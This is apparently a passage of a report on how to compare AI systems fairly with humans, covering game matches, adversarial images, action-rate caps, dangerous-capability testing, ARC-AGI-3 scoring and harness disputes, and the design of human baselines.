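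The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's own network to predict its replies. One could object that no human champion has ever faced an opponent with these advantages. If someone could play millions of games against Lee Sedol without him learning from them, they might find a fatal habit in his game too. Human champions have sometimes been the ones at a disadvantage in preparation. Before the 1997 match, IBM's team prepared openings for Deep Blue with Kasparov in mind, while Kasparov complained that he had not been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games. None of IBM's special preparation came up in the match, but Kasparov's complaint about the lack of information was reasonable.

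Still, Pelrine won by using one idea repeatedly, and he needed neither access to KataGo's network during the game nor millions of attempts. A professional who lost to it once would look out for it in the next game, whereas KataGo could not learn from its defeats until someone retrained it.

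## Which differences between humans and machines should be equalised?

Complaints about contests between people and programs usually concern one advantage at a time, such as AlphaStar's aim or the mechanical device that pressed Watson's buzzer. Canaan and colleagues sorted them into seven dimensions of fairness. They start from the common view in sport that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. For example, giving physically stronger players better chess pieces would be unfair because strength should affect weightlifting but not chess.

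| Dimension | What would have to be equal | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives, and its form | A person clicks on a unit to check its health, while a program reads the number from a list |
| Output | The ways of acting, including speed and precision | A person aims a mouse, while a program names its target |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | A program plays for thousands of years before its first match |
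| Knowledge | Access to facts that others have compiled | Deep Blue could look up openings in a database during the game |
| Compute | Processing power | Deep Blue examined far more positions than Kasparov could |
| Psychological | The effects of emotion and tiredness | Kasparov needed rest and Deep Blue did not |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | A person expects a cracked wall to break if someone bombs it |

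Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a human and a machine can be completely fair, because the two differ to some degree on every dimension. To remove all the differences, developers would have to build something essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experience. Some differences are also hard to measure. Energy use is one example, because nobody knows how much of a chess player's energy goes into the chess.

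Correcting for the differences also has no obvious stopping point. If Deep Blue is allowed to look up openings, perhaps Kasparov should have the same database, and then a spare board to try out moves. If the corrections went far enough, Kasparov would be playing whatever moves a chess program gave him. One could restrict the program instead, but a determined critic could call any technique mere calculation and ask for a ban on it.

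The argument supports the conclusion Canaan and colleagues care about most, that beating people at one game does not show human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show that every comparison is unfair for every purpose. They define a difference as unfair only if it should not affect the game, and they accept that organisers of human contests mostly regulate input and output. Organisers treat knowledge, calculation and calm nerves as part of a player's skill. A chess tournament can show who plays better chess even though no two human players are equal in all seven respects. Which differences to equalise depends on what the comparison is meant to establish.

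### The black box view

*When Are We Done with Games?* (Justesen, Debus and Risi, 2019) proposes equalising only perception and movement. It treats each competitor as a black box whose training, knowledge and computing power don't matter. *Algorithms for Adaptive Game-playing Agents* (Justesen, 2019) points out that human tournaments work this way too, since nobody checks how the contestants prepared or what their IQs are. Justesen regards training quickly and with many parallel copies as strengths of AI that organisers should not handicap.

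On this view, the contest itself should have the same format as a human championship, with several opponents, series of games and the full choice of maps or characters. Justesen judges that AlphaGo met this standard, because Lee Sedol could study its published games against the European champion Fan Hui and the match followed the official rules. OpenAI Five fell short because its matches were limited to 17 heroes and it received exact distances. The December version of AlphaStar also fell short, because it played one race on one map and did not need to move a camera. Neither program could click on the wrong thing by accident. MaNa also had no recordings of AlphaStar to study, while AlphaStar's developers knew whom it would face.

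OpenAI's updates to an earlier one-against-one Dota program in 2017, made between series against different professionals, are harder to classify. If the developers were acting as coaches, this was normal preparation. Justesen leans towards treating an updated program as a new competitor and would forbid changes within a series, but he thinks organisers need an explicit rule.

The black box view gives organisers a standard they can apply. It suits the claim that a program would deserve to win a tournament, but not the claim that it learns as efficiently as a person, because it leaves out training. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, also sets practice aside. He is mainly concerned with how an agent makes decisions during the test, rather than how many games it needed to reach its level of skill.

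Even perception and movement are hard to equalise. Madan notes that after DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera, it could still click on units at the edge of the screen when only a few of their pixels were visible.

The form of the information also matters, and the better form can depend on the task. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave language models the same capabilities through two interfaces, one with typed commands and the other with MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. On a set of household tasks described in text, the model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with typed commands and 20.1 with MCP. On a set of online shopping tasks, it scored slightly higher with MCP (64.4) than with typed commands (59.5). Testers therefore have a reason to try several interfaces before they attribute a low score to the model.

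### Limiting one side, or changing the task

Firestone suggests placing human-like limits on machines, placing machine-like limits on humans, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Testers don't have to do all three in one experiment.

His example of limiting machines is adversarial images, which are pictures altered to make a network mislabel them. People often can't see the alterations, so some researchers concluded that networks process images completely differently from people. But a person looks at a screen with imperfect eyes, while the network receives the exact value of every pixel. Some alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to display at all.

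In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues put an artificial "retina" in front of ten networks. It blurred each picture away from the centre, much as the eye does. They then altered pictures so that these networks would, for example, mistake a cat for a dog. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by random patterns, and asked them to press one of two buttons. People make some mistakes after such a short glimpse even when the pictures are unaltered, so small effects are easier to detect. The short glimpse also gives the brain less time for the kinds of feedback that these networks lack.

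The alterations influenced people's answers. Elsayed and colleagues checked that the alterations weren't just spoiling the pictures by including pictures with the same alteration turned upside down. They also tested whether an alteration could steer people towards a particular wrong answer by offering only wrong answers. For example, they showed an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog, with "cat" and "dog" as the only choices.

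The experiment limited the networks by adding a simulated retina and limited the people by giving them very little viewing time. It suggests that some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from differences in eyes and viewing time. It is much weaker evidence about everyday sight. The alterations were large enough for people to notice, but someone with unlimited time would still recognise the original animal.

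*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) asked people to guess a machine's labels for images by choosing from given labels, as machines must. Its result held across eight experiments with five sets of images. In the version Firestone describes, people chose between the machine's label, such as "crossword puzzle", and one or more random alternatives, such as "bagel". Networks of this kind typically choose from about a thousand labels, so people had an easier task.

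Sometimes humans and machines need different test materials. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a picture showing its cockpit and wheel, but that their accuracy drops sharply if the patch shrinks any further. Neural networks' accuracy fell gradually, which suggested that they recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. However, the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply. The sharp drop was therefore not unique to humans, although people and the network still relied on different parts of the picture.

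A difference that remains after such changes deserves more weight. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them did about as well as guessing. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The limits of human eyesight can't explain this, because people did better. The choice of labels can't explain it either, because people and networks both had only "same" and "different". Firestone therefore accepts it as a real difference between people and those networks. He compares it with an attempt to teach a chimpanzee sign language so that its vocal tract would not hold it back. The chimpanzee learned some signs but not the grammar.

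### Match the constraint, go below it, or vary it

If reaction time or action rate could distort a result, the most direct remedy is to give the machine the human's constraint. DeepMind tried to do this by capping AlphaStar at 22 actions in five seconds. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an AI for the game Blade & Soul whose decisions took effect after an average delay of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides also played the same type of character with the same skills.

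Three versions of the AI, all with the same average delay, played against professionals. The aggressive version won 11 of 12 games, the balanced one 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. Playing style seems to have mattered a great deal even with the delay, though the number of games is small. Matching an average is also debatable, because people react more slowly in a confusing fight and a fixed delay does not reflect that.

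Testers can match conditions for office work too. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which an AI agent builds other agents for a simulated business user, had two people attempt each task. Like the agent, they could question the simulated user, and their work was scored in the same way. They had a flexible limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. This suggests that a person working with the model can do better than the agent, but it does not show how an unaided person would do. The agent's score was also an average over three successful builds, which would overstate its performance if other builds had failed.

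A tester can avoid disputes over the exact level of a human ability by limiting the machine to a clearly lower level. If professionals need about 250 milliseconds to react and a program wins with a 500-millisecond delay, faster reflexes cannot explain the win. The program may still have an advantage in aim or information, which would need its own handicap. A loss is hard to interpret, because the handicap may have caused it.

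The most informative procedure is to vary the constraint and report performance at each level. Suppose two programs play a fast strategy game against the same panel of professionals. Their developers train a separate version for each limit on actions per minute, so that no version relies on speed it no longer has. Each version plays 100 games. The professionals average 200 useful actions a minute, and the programs' limits also count only useful actions.

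| Cap on actions per minute | Program A wins | Program B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12% | 46% |
| 120 | 31% | 66% |
| 180 | 44% | 78% |
| 240 | 56% | 82% |
| 360 | 71% | 84% |
| No cap | 85% | 85% |

Without a cap, the programs look equally good. Program A reaches 50% with a cap of about 210 actions a minute, halfway between 180 and 240. Program B reaches it with a cap of 60 + 60 × (50 − 46) / (66 − 46), or 72 actions a minute, about a third of the professionals' rate.

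The results support the claim that both programs beat these professionals when there is no limit on the programs' speed. At the professionals' own rate of 200, linear interpolation between the neighbouring results gives an estimated win rate of 48% for A and about 79% for B. The results therefore provide no evidence that A makes better decisions than the professionals. B wins easily even without a speed advantage, but showing that it makes better decisions would still require ruling out better aim and extra information.

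The crossing point is only approximate. With 100 games at each cap, chance could easily shift A's win rate near the crossing by 7 percentage points in either direction. Between caps of 180 and 240, the win rate rises by one point for every five actions, so A's true crossing point could lie between about 175 and 245. With 1,000 games at each cap, the range would shrink to about 200 to 220. The verdict on A's decisions depends just as much on the human figure. If the professionals really made 300 useful actions a minute, A would win about 63% of games at equal speed, and the verdict would change.

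Plotting a curve takes many games, and professionals get tired and learn as they play. So the tester should use the caps in random order, because otherwise the professionals would have had the most practice against whichever version came last.

### The claim decides what to equalise

When a claim is about decision-making, differences in speed, perception or precision are confounds, meaning they could produce the same result as a difference in decision-making. Any obstacle that holds the machine back is also a confound.

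When researchers test whether a machine works like a human mind, differences in speed and mistakes are part of the evidence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes scoring a model on how closely its accuracy, errors and response times match people's. Under its accuracy measure, a model loses marks for outperforming people as well as for underperforming. Testers who first slowed the model to match human response times would be creating the resemblance they were trying to measure.

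When a claim is about economic effects or danger, speed is part of the capability. Canaan and colleagues themselves point out that acting quickly and having access to more information than a person could process may be extremely desirable outside games. An employer can also run many copies of a program at once, and the copies don't get tired. Disadvantages count too, and Canaan and colleagues note that replacing a worker is impractical if the machine costs several times as much.

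Some of those disadvantages come from the interface. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five models on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that are easy for people, 44.4% were hard for the models (average score below 0.3). The paper attributes this mainly to the demands of seeing and operating the screen. Someone studying the models' reasoning would want to remove those demands from the test, but an office manager should keep them if the job involves the same screens.

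Limiting AI agents to human speed could hide much of what they can do in practice. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave AI agents the same fresh challenges as human teams in a live hacking competition. Advanced agents outscored most of the human teams in about a fifth of the total running time. The best one scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, and cost $96.32 to run. Slowing the agents down might have taught the testers more about skill, but a defender needs to know what an attacker could do with the agents at full speed.

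Parallel copies can matter even more than speed. Suppose an expert finds a way into a system in 20% of one-hour attempts, and an AI agent in only 2%. If someone runs 200 independent copies of the agent for an hour, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The expert would need about 18 hours of attempts to reach the same chance. Comparing one attempt each would show that the expert is better at the task, but would badly understate the danger the agent poses.

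### Why tests of danger need strong elicitation and a margin

Agent design also made a large difference in the hacking competition. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* reports that agents with long-term planning and good interactive tools did best, while those with restricted tools tended to stop improving early. With weaker models, every design did badly. A tester who tried a strong model only with restricted tools would have underestimated it, and an attacker would be free to use better tools.

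If a test overstates a model's danger, the developer may delay a useful product or add safeguards that hinder legitimate work. If the test understates it, people may use the model to do serious harm, and a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) cannot take them back. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore have good reason to work hard at elicitation.

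Developers can't try everything that users will think of later, so they need a safety margin. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can match experts, who solve 60% of a set of problems. The model solves 45% in testing, but better tools have raised the scores of earlier models by up to a third after release. An increase of a third would take this model to 60%, so the developer should strengthen the safeguards at 45% rather than wait for 60%. The right margin depends on how much scores have risen in the past and how much harm a mistake could do, though too wide a margin also has drawbacks.

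One objection to unlimited attempts is that the results misrepresent what a real user could do. Few people can pay for 10,000 attempts. A user may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and in a real attack, failed attempts may alert the defender or lock the account. A hacking competition hides some of these problems if it confirms correct answers at once and does not punish wrong ones. In biology, by contrast, checking a single answer may take weeks of laboratory work.

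The objection is correct if the claim is about an ordinary user. It is weaker if the claim is that a model is safe to release, because that claim must also cover well-funded, patient users. Generous conditions also help to rule out danger. If a model fails despite every reasonable help, that is convincing evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, just as a program's win despite a handicap is convincing evidence of skill. Success only on the 10,000th attempt does not yet prove that the model is dangerous in practice.

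Testers can answer the objection by plotting another curve, the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 10,000 attempts, and reporting the cost at each point and who or what picked out the correct answers. If a model succeeds half the time with ten attempts that cost $5, and the answers can be checked for free, most users could get the same result. If it needs 10,000 attempts and an expert to read them all, the main limit is the expert's time, and the tester should find out whether the expert could have solved the problem faster alone.

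## How much does the software around a model change its score against humans?

A harness can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. In September 2026 the organisation behind the benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, on a scale where 100% is meant to represent human-level play. Whether the model had caught up with people therefore seemed to depend on the software around it, and it also depends on what "human-level" means in this test.

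### The games and the score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that a symbol must go through several changes on its way across a map before it fits its destination.

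The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects, so general knowledge helps little. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The rest are hidden and harder, and official scores for AI models come from 55 of them.

People see the grid as a coloured picture, while models receive it as text, with a number for each colour. The content is the same, but the form can matter a great deal, as o3's results on ConceptARC showed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The foundation instead concluded that neither perception nor the format was holding models back, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game with a harness built at Duke University. But that harness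 let the model run code on the record of earlier screens. The result does not rule out a problem with perception, because a program that picks out shapes could have got around it.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as how far it gets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) shows why. The program that won an early competition completed 18 levels, but it used 255,964 actions to do so, many of them clicks that did nothing. To penalise this kind of search, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* scores each completed level as follows:

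level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI scores 100% for taking 10, 25% for taking 20, and 1% for taking 100. An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115% for the level. The formula in the technical paper would allow slightly more, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more.

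Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and an AI completes the first five:

| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | not completed | 0% | 6 | 0.00 |

The AI earns 8.25 of 21 points, or 39%, although it completed 83% of the levels. Even with perfect efficiency, it could not have earned more than 15 of 21 points, or 71%, because ARC Prize caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed.

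Only actions that affect the game count toward the score, so a model can reason before each move for as long as its budget allows without penalty. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation expects this limit to make a negligible difference, because a model that finished a level so slowly would earn less than 4% for that level. However, a model stopped on level 2 also never reaches levels 3 to 6, which carry 18 of the 21 points in the example. If a model learns slowly at first but would then play well, the limit could therefore lower its score more than the foundation suggests.

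### What 100% means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public (the technical paper gives 486), who played at a test centre in San Francisco. They got about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person could play each game only once but could restart the current level. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Only first plays count, because the benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently someone learns a new game. In the preview, people who kept replaying a game got close to the smallest possible number of moves.

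The bonus rewarded people for finishing a game, not for saving moves. Models don't know how the score works either, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This is fair to both sides, but the human baseline is not the best people could do if they tried to save moves.

At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player. The foundation found that luck could influence this baseline too much. In at least one level, an early choice that players could only guess at might rule out the shortest solution. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the "upper median" of the players who completed the level, which is the third-best player if four or five complete it. At the same time, it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a weak result on one level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. The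 two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

Under the new maximum, an AI can score 100% even if it does worse than the median on one level, although ARC Prize says that 100% means matching or beating the median on every level. In a six-level game, for example, an AI that earned 115% on the first five levels could take about a quarter more actions than the median on the last level and still score 100%.

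More importantly, the median leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. In the public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Two games had only two finishers each, out of 12 players in one and 14 in the other. In the game with 12 players, the median player completed two of the six levels, which gives a score of at most 3/21, or 14%. The baseline for that game's last level comes from the slower of the two people who finished.

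So the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI used the official records of play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given that people finished only 42% of their plays. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the hidden games, where the average is probably lower because the games are harder. An AI score between 48% and 100% could support either "below human level" or "better than most people", depending on whether the AI should have to match a successful person or the average one.

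### What the model could remember

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones. These scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing mathematical problems, so it looked at how Sol had played. Sol had spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

Much of the trouble came from the official harness, which threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before a model finished it.

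OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

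ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the hidden games for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies:

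| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra generally did better when it reasoned more, though it did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason in private does its working in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The results with reasoning switched off suggest that the adapter's handling of history mattered a great deal, because there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve.

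The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. On games that Astra solved in both setups, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter and finished more than three times as fast.

### Mismatched headlines

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many outlets compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including the technology site TNW, which later acknowledged its mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's score came from a run with the adapter, while Sol's came from a run with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

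TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. In OpenAI's July test, Sol kept its reasoning and used compaction, but it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra had similar help and was almost perfect on the harder ones. The harness can't explain that difference, so Astra must be much better at these games than Sol.

A similar mistake had appeared in July, when The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's harness, while Opus's came from the hidden games with the official harness. Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games with the official harness.

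Even the foundation's own summary makes this mistake easy. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness, so 7.78% for GPT-5.6 appears in the same column as 99.95% for GPT-6. By late November 2026 the list also had 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The Standard scores, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives in a report on the foundation's December results, are much further apart:

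| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's second score comes from the unlabelled list, but it is almost certainly an adapter score because it is so far above the Standard one. Claude leads with the Standard harness, and OpenAI's model leads with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon looks far behind both on one measure and level with Claude on the other.

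### Which harness is closer to a human player?

ARC Prize uses a single, minimal harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions and to avoid rewarding the human ingenuity that goes into a custom-built harness. The Duke harness, for example, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

That is a strong argument against harnesses designed around particular games, but remembering one's own reasoning is useful in any game. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he would exclude harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but considers this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and cost.

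The Standard harness can also put some companies' models at a disadvantage, even though it gives every model the same software. When the harness discards private reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more than one that writes full notes. There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI connection that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. Those settings suit a claim about what the product can do, but the developer controls them. A company could add a game-playing tool to its product and then insist that the model be tested with it. Chollet's rule excluding anything developed for ARC-AGI-3 guards against this.

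ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep. That is a reasonable requirement for such a system, but the foundation did not apply it to people. The testers in San Francisco could remember their last move and their reason for it without having written down their plan. ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information. They may have been told the same things, but under the Standard harness only the people kept their own thoughts.

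For the claim that a model learns new games as efficiently as people do, I think the adapter is the closer match to the conditions people played under. The match isn't exact, because a model can reread earlier grids cell by cell, while a person remembers them only roughly. The human testers also had no scratch pad. Researchers could instead test people under conditions similar to the Standard harness by running each game as a relay, with a new player making each move after seeing the last 40 screens and earlier players' notes. If people's scores fell sharply too, the Standard harness would be measuring how well someone copes with forgetting as well as how well they learn.

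With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore needed less experience of these games than the typical person who succeeded. Unlimited thinking may explain part of this, since people had only 20 to 30 minutes and might have used fewer actions with more time to think about each one.

The Standard score is still useful because it shows what a model can do despite a handicap. Astra's 62.7% on the hidden games is above OpenAI's 48% estimate for people on the easier public games, so Astra probably did better than the average tester even with a poor memory. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of the real world lacks.

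### Code, second attempts and Pokémon

Other harnesses give a model tools that the human testers didn't have. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. Because the human testers couldn't run code, ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

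*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema that relies mainly on this kind of programming. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model had scored 13.3% on these games with the official harness and 38.3% with a better memory.

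Part of that last jump came from second attempts. Sol replayed every game on which it had scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result. People had only one attempt. Developers can also study the public games while they build a harness, which is why ARC Prize leaves public scores off its official leaderboard. But Schema is good evidence that Sol could find the rules of most of these games with the right tools. A fair comparison with people would need to let human programmers write code for the same games and give them a second attempt at the ones they did badly on.

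Strands Agents develops another general-purpose harness. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score of 99.95% using that harness with the model's official score of 30.16%. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games, so the two scores probably come from different games as well as different harnesses.

Developers have also used Pokémon to show what models can do with little help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a "vision-only" harness, which shows the model the game's screen, as a person would see it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also finished the game using screenshots. Screenshots are closer to what a human player sees than a grid of numbers is, and Sol's success with them makes its 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even more surprising.

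As with NetHack, part of the contrast may come from familiarity, because the ARC-AGI-3 games were new and FireRed was not. OpenAI's other examples include a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended, though it is a sequel to a well-known game. None of these examples includes the number of moves first-time human players needed. They show that Sol can finish long games when it can see the screen, but not that it learns them as quickly as people do.

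## Who stands for "the human", and how should that person be tested?

Readers need to know as much about the people in a comparison as about the model's harness, but published studies often leave out details about the people. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. They used a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, based on research into measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, though many claims of "super-human" performance depend on these methods.

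Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, note that a 2015 claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images relied on a single human annotator. They recommend that researchers first consider which abilities each side brings to the task and which of those the test is meant to measure. Researchers should then give both sides the same questions, or at least questions of similar kind and difficulty. Finally, they should run the human side like a psychology experiment, with a small pilot, fair pay, attention checks, questions in random order and a measure of how much people differ. Members of the research team should not take the test.

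Their own experiment tested one-shot learning, which is recognising a new kind of object after seeing one example. They recruited crowdworkers and kept 134 after checking the quality of their answers. People saw five examples each of five kinds of computer-generated object, then one example of a sixth kind, and had to sort further objects into the six kinds. The objects were meaningless shapes, so everyday knowledge gave people no advantage. Because people remember pictures poorly compared with a program, which stores them perfectly, the experiment gave them blurred reminders of the earlier pictures to keep the test from depending on memory.

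When the objects were easy to tell apart, people recognised the new kind 95.8% of the time and the program 54.4%. When they were hard to tell apart, the program did better than people on the kinds with five examples (79.6% against 71.9%) but much worse on the new kind (36.7% against 70.4%). A single overall score would have hidden this difference. People may have compared objects directly with the blurred pictures, despite being told not to, which could have raised their scores.

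### Which people?

Comparing a tax program with crowdworkers could show that taxpayers should ask the program instead of guessing. To claim that the program could do a tax adviser's job, its developer would need to test practising advisers. Accounting students would be cheaper to recruit, but beating them would show only that the program does better than people who are still learning.

Screening can change the group further. The human scores for six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks came only from crowdworkers who had scored at or above the median in training. This helps exclude people who misunderstood the task, but the resulting scores describe the better half of the workers rather than a typical worker.

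Some newer studies match people to the task. *GAIN* (2026), which tests how models make decisions when rules are imperfect, recruited people aged 23 or older with work experience. *SciPredict* (2026) asks for predictions of experimental results in physics, chemistry and biology. About three-quarters of the people in its human baseline had doctorates, and everyone answered questions from their own area.

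Matching is harder when a benchmark covers more fields than any one person knows. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams of four or five, and Epoch AI compared them with OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark. No team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields tested, so Epoch AI thinks the teams' average score understates what a fully qualified team could do.

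How researchers find people also matters. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether models that play a character stay consistent, used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. The researchers stopped at 63 people because the average scores no longer changed significantly from one wave of recruits to the next. But each new average included everyone recruited earlier, so a large change was unlikely. The last comparison, for example, was between all 63 people and 53 of the same 63. Even a stable average could also come from an unusual circle of friends. The paper acknowledges that this method limits how representative the baseline is.

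### Instructions, practice and pay

The people in *GAIN* read the same instructions as the models but chose an answer by clicking a button, while the models wrote theirs in a structured format. This difference is sensible because making people write in that format would have added a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. To catch inattentive workers, the researchers inserted dummy questions that told people which answer to choose.

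Experts may need much more preparation. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. They paid 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before the test. An AI "Coder" carried out the experiments that a person or model described.

A monitoring program rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per human attempt, compared with 0.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, usually because the person had left out details. The human rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, so people were probably still learning what the monitor would accept. Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider this clear evidence that the test held people back, because a rejected description used no computing time. But it did use some of the expert's own time, and a practice session on an unrelated problem could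 have removed most of this disadvantage.

The effect of practice can also be confused with the effect of other help. In *SciPredict*, each person answered the questions once and then again with background information. This matched the models' two test conditions, but a person who does better the second time may have benefited from the information or from thinking about the question again. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people a second round without the information.

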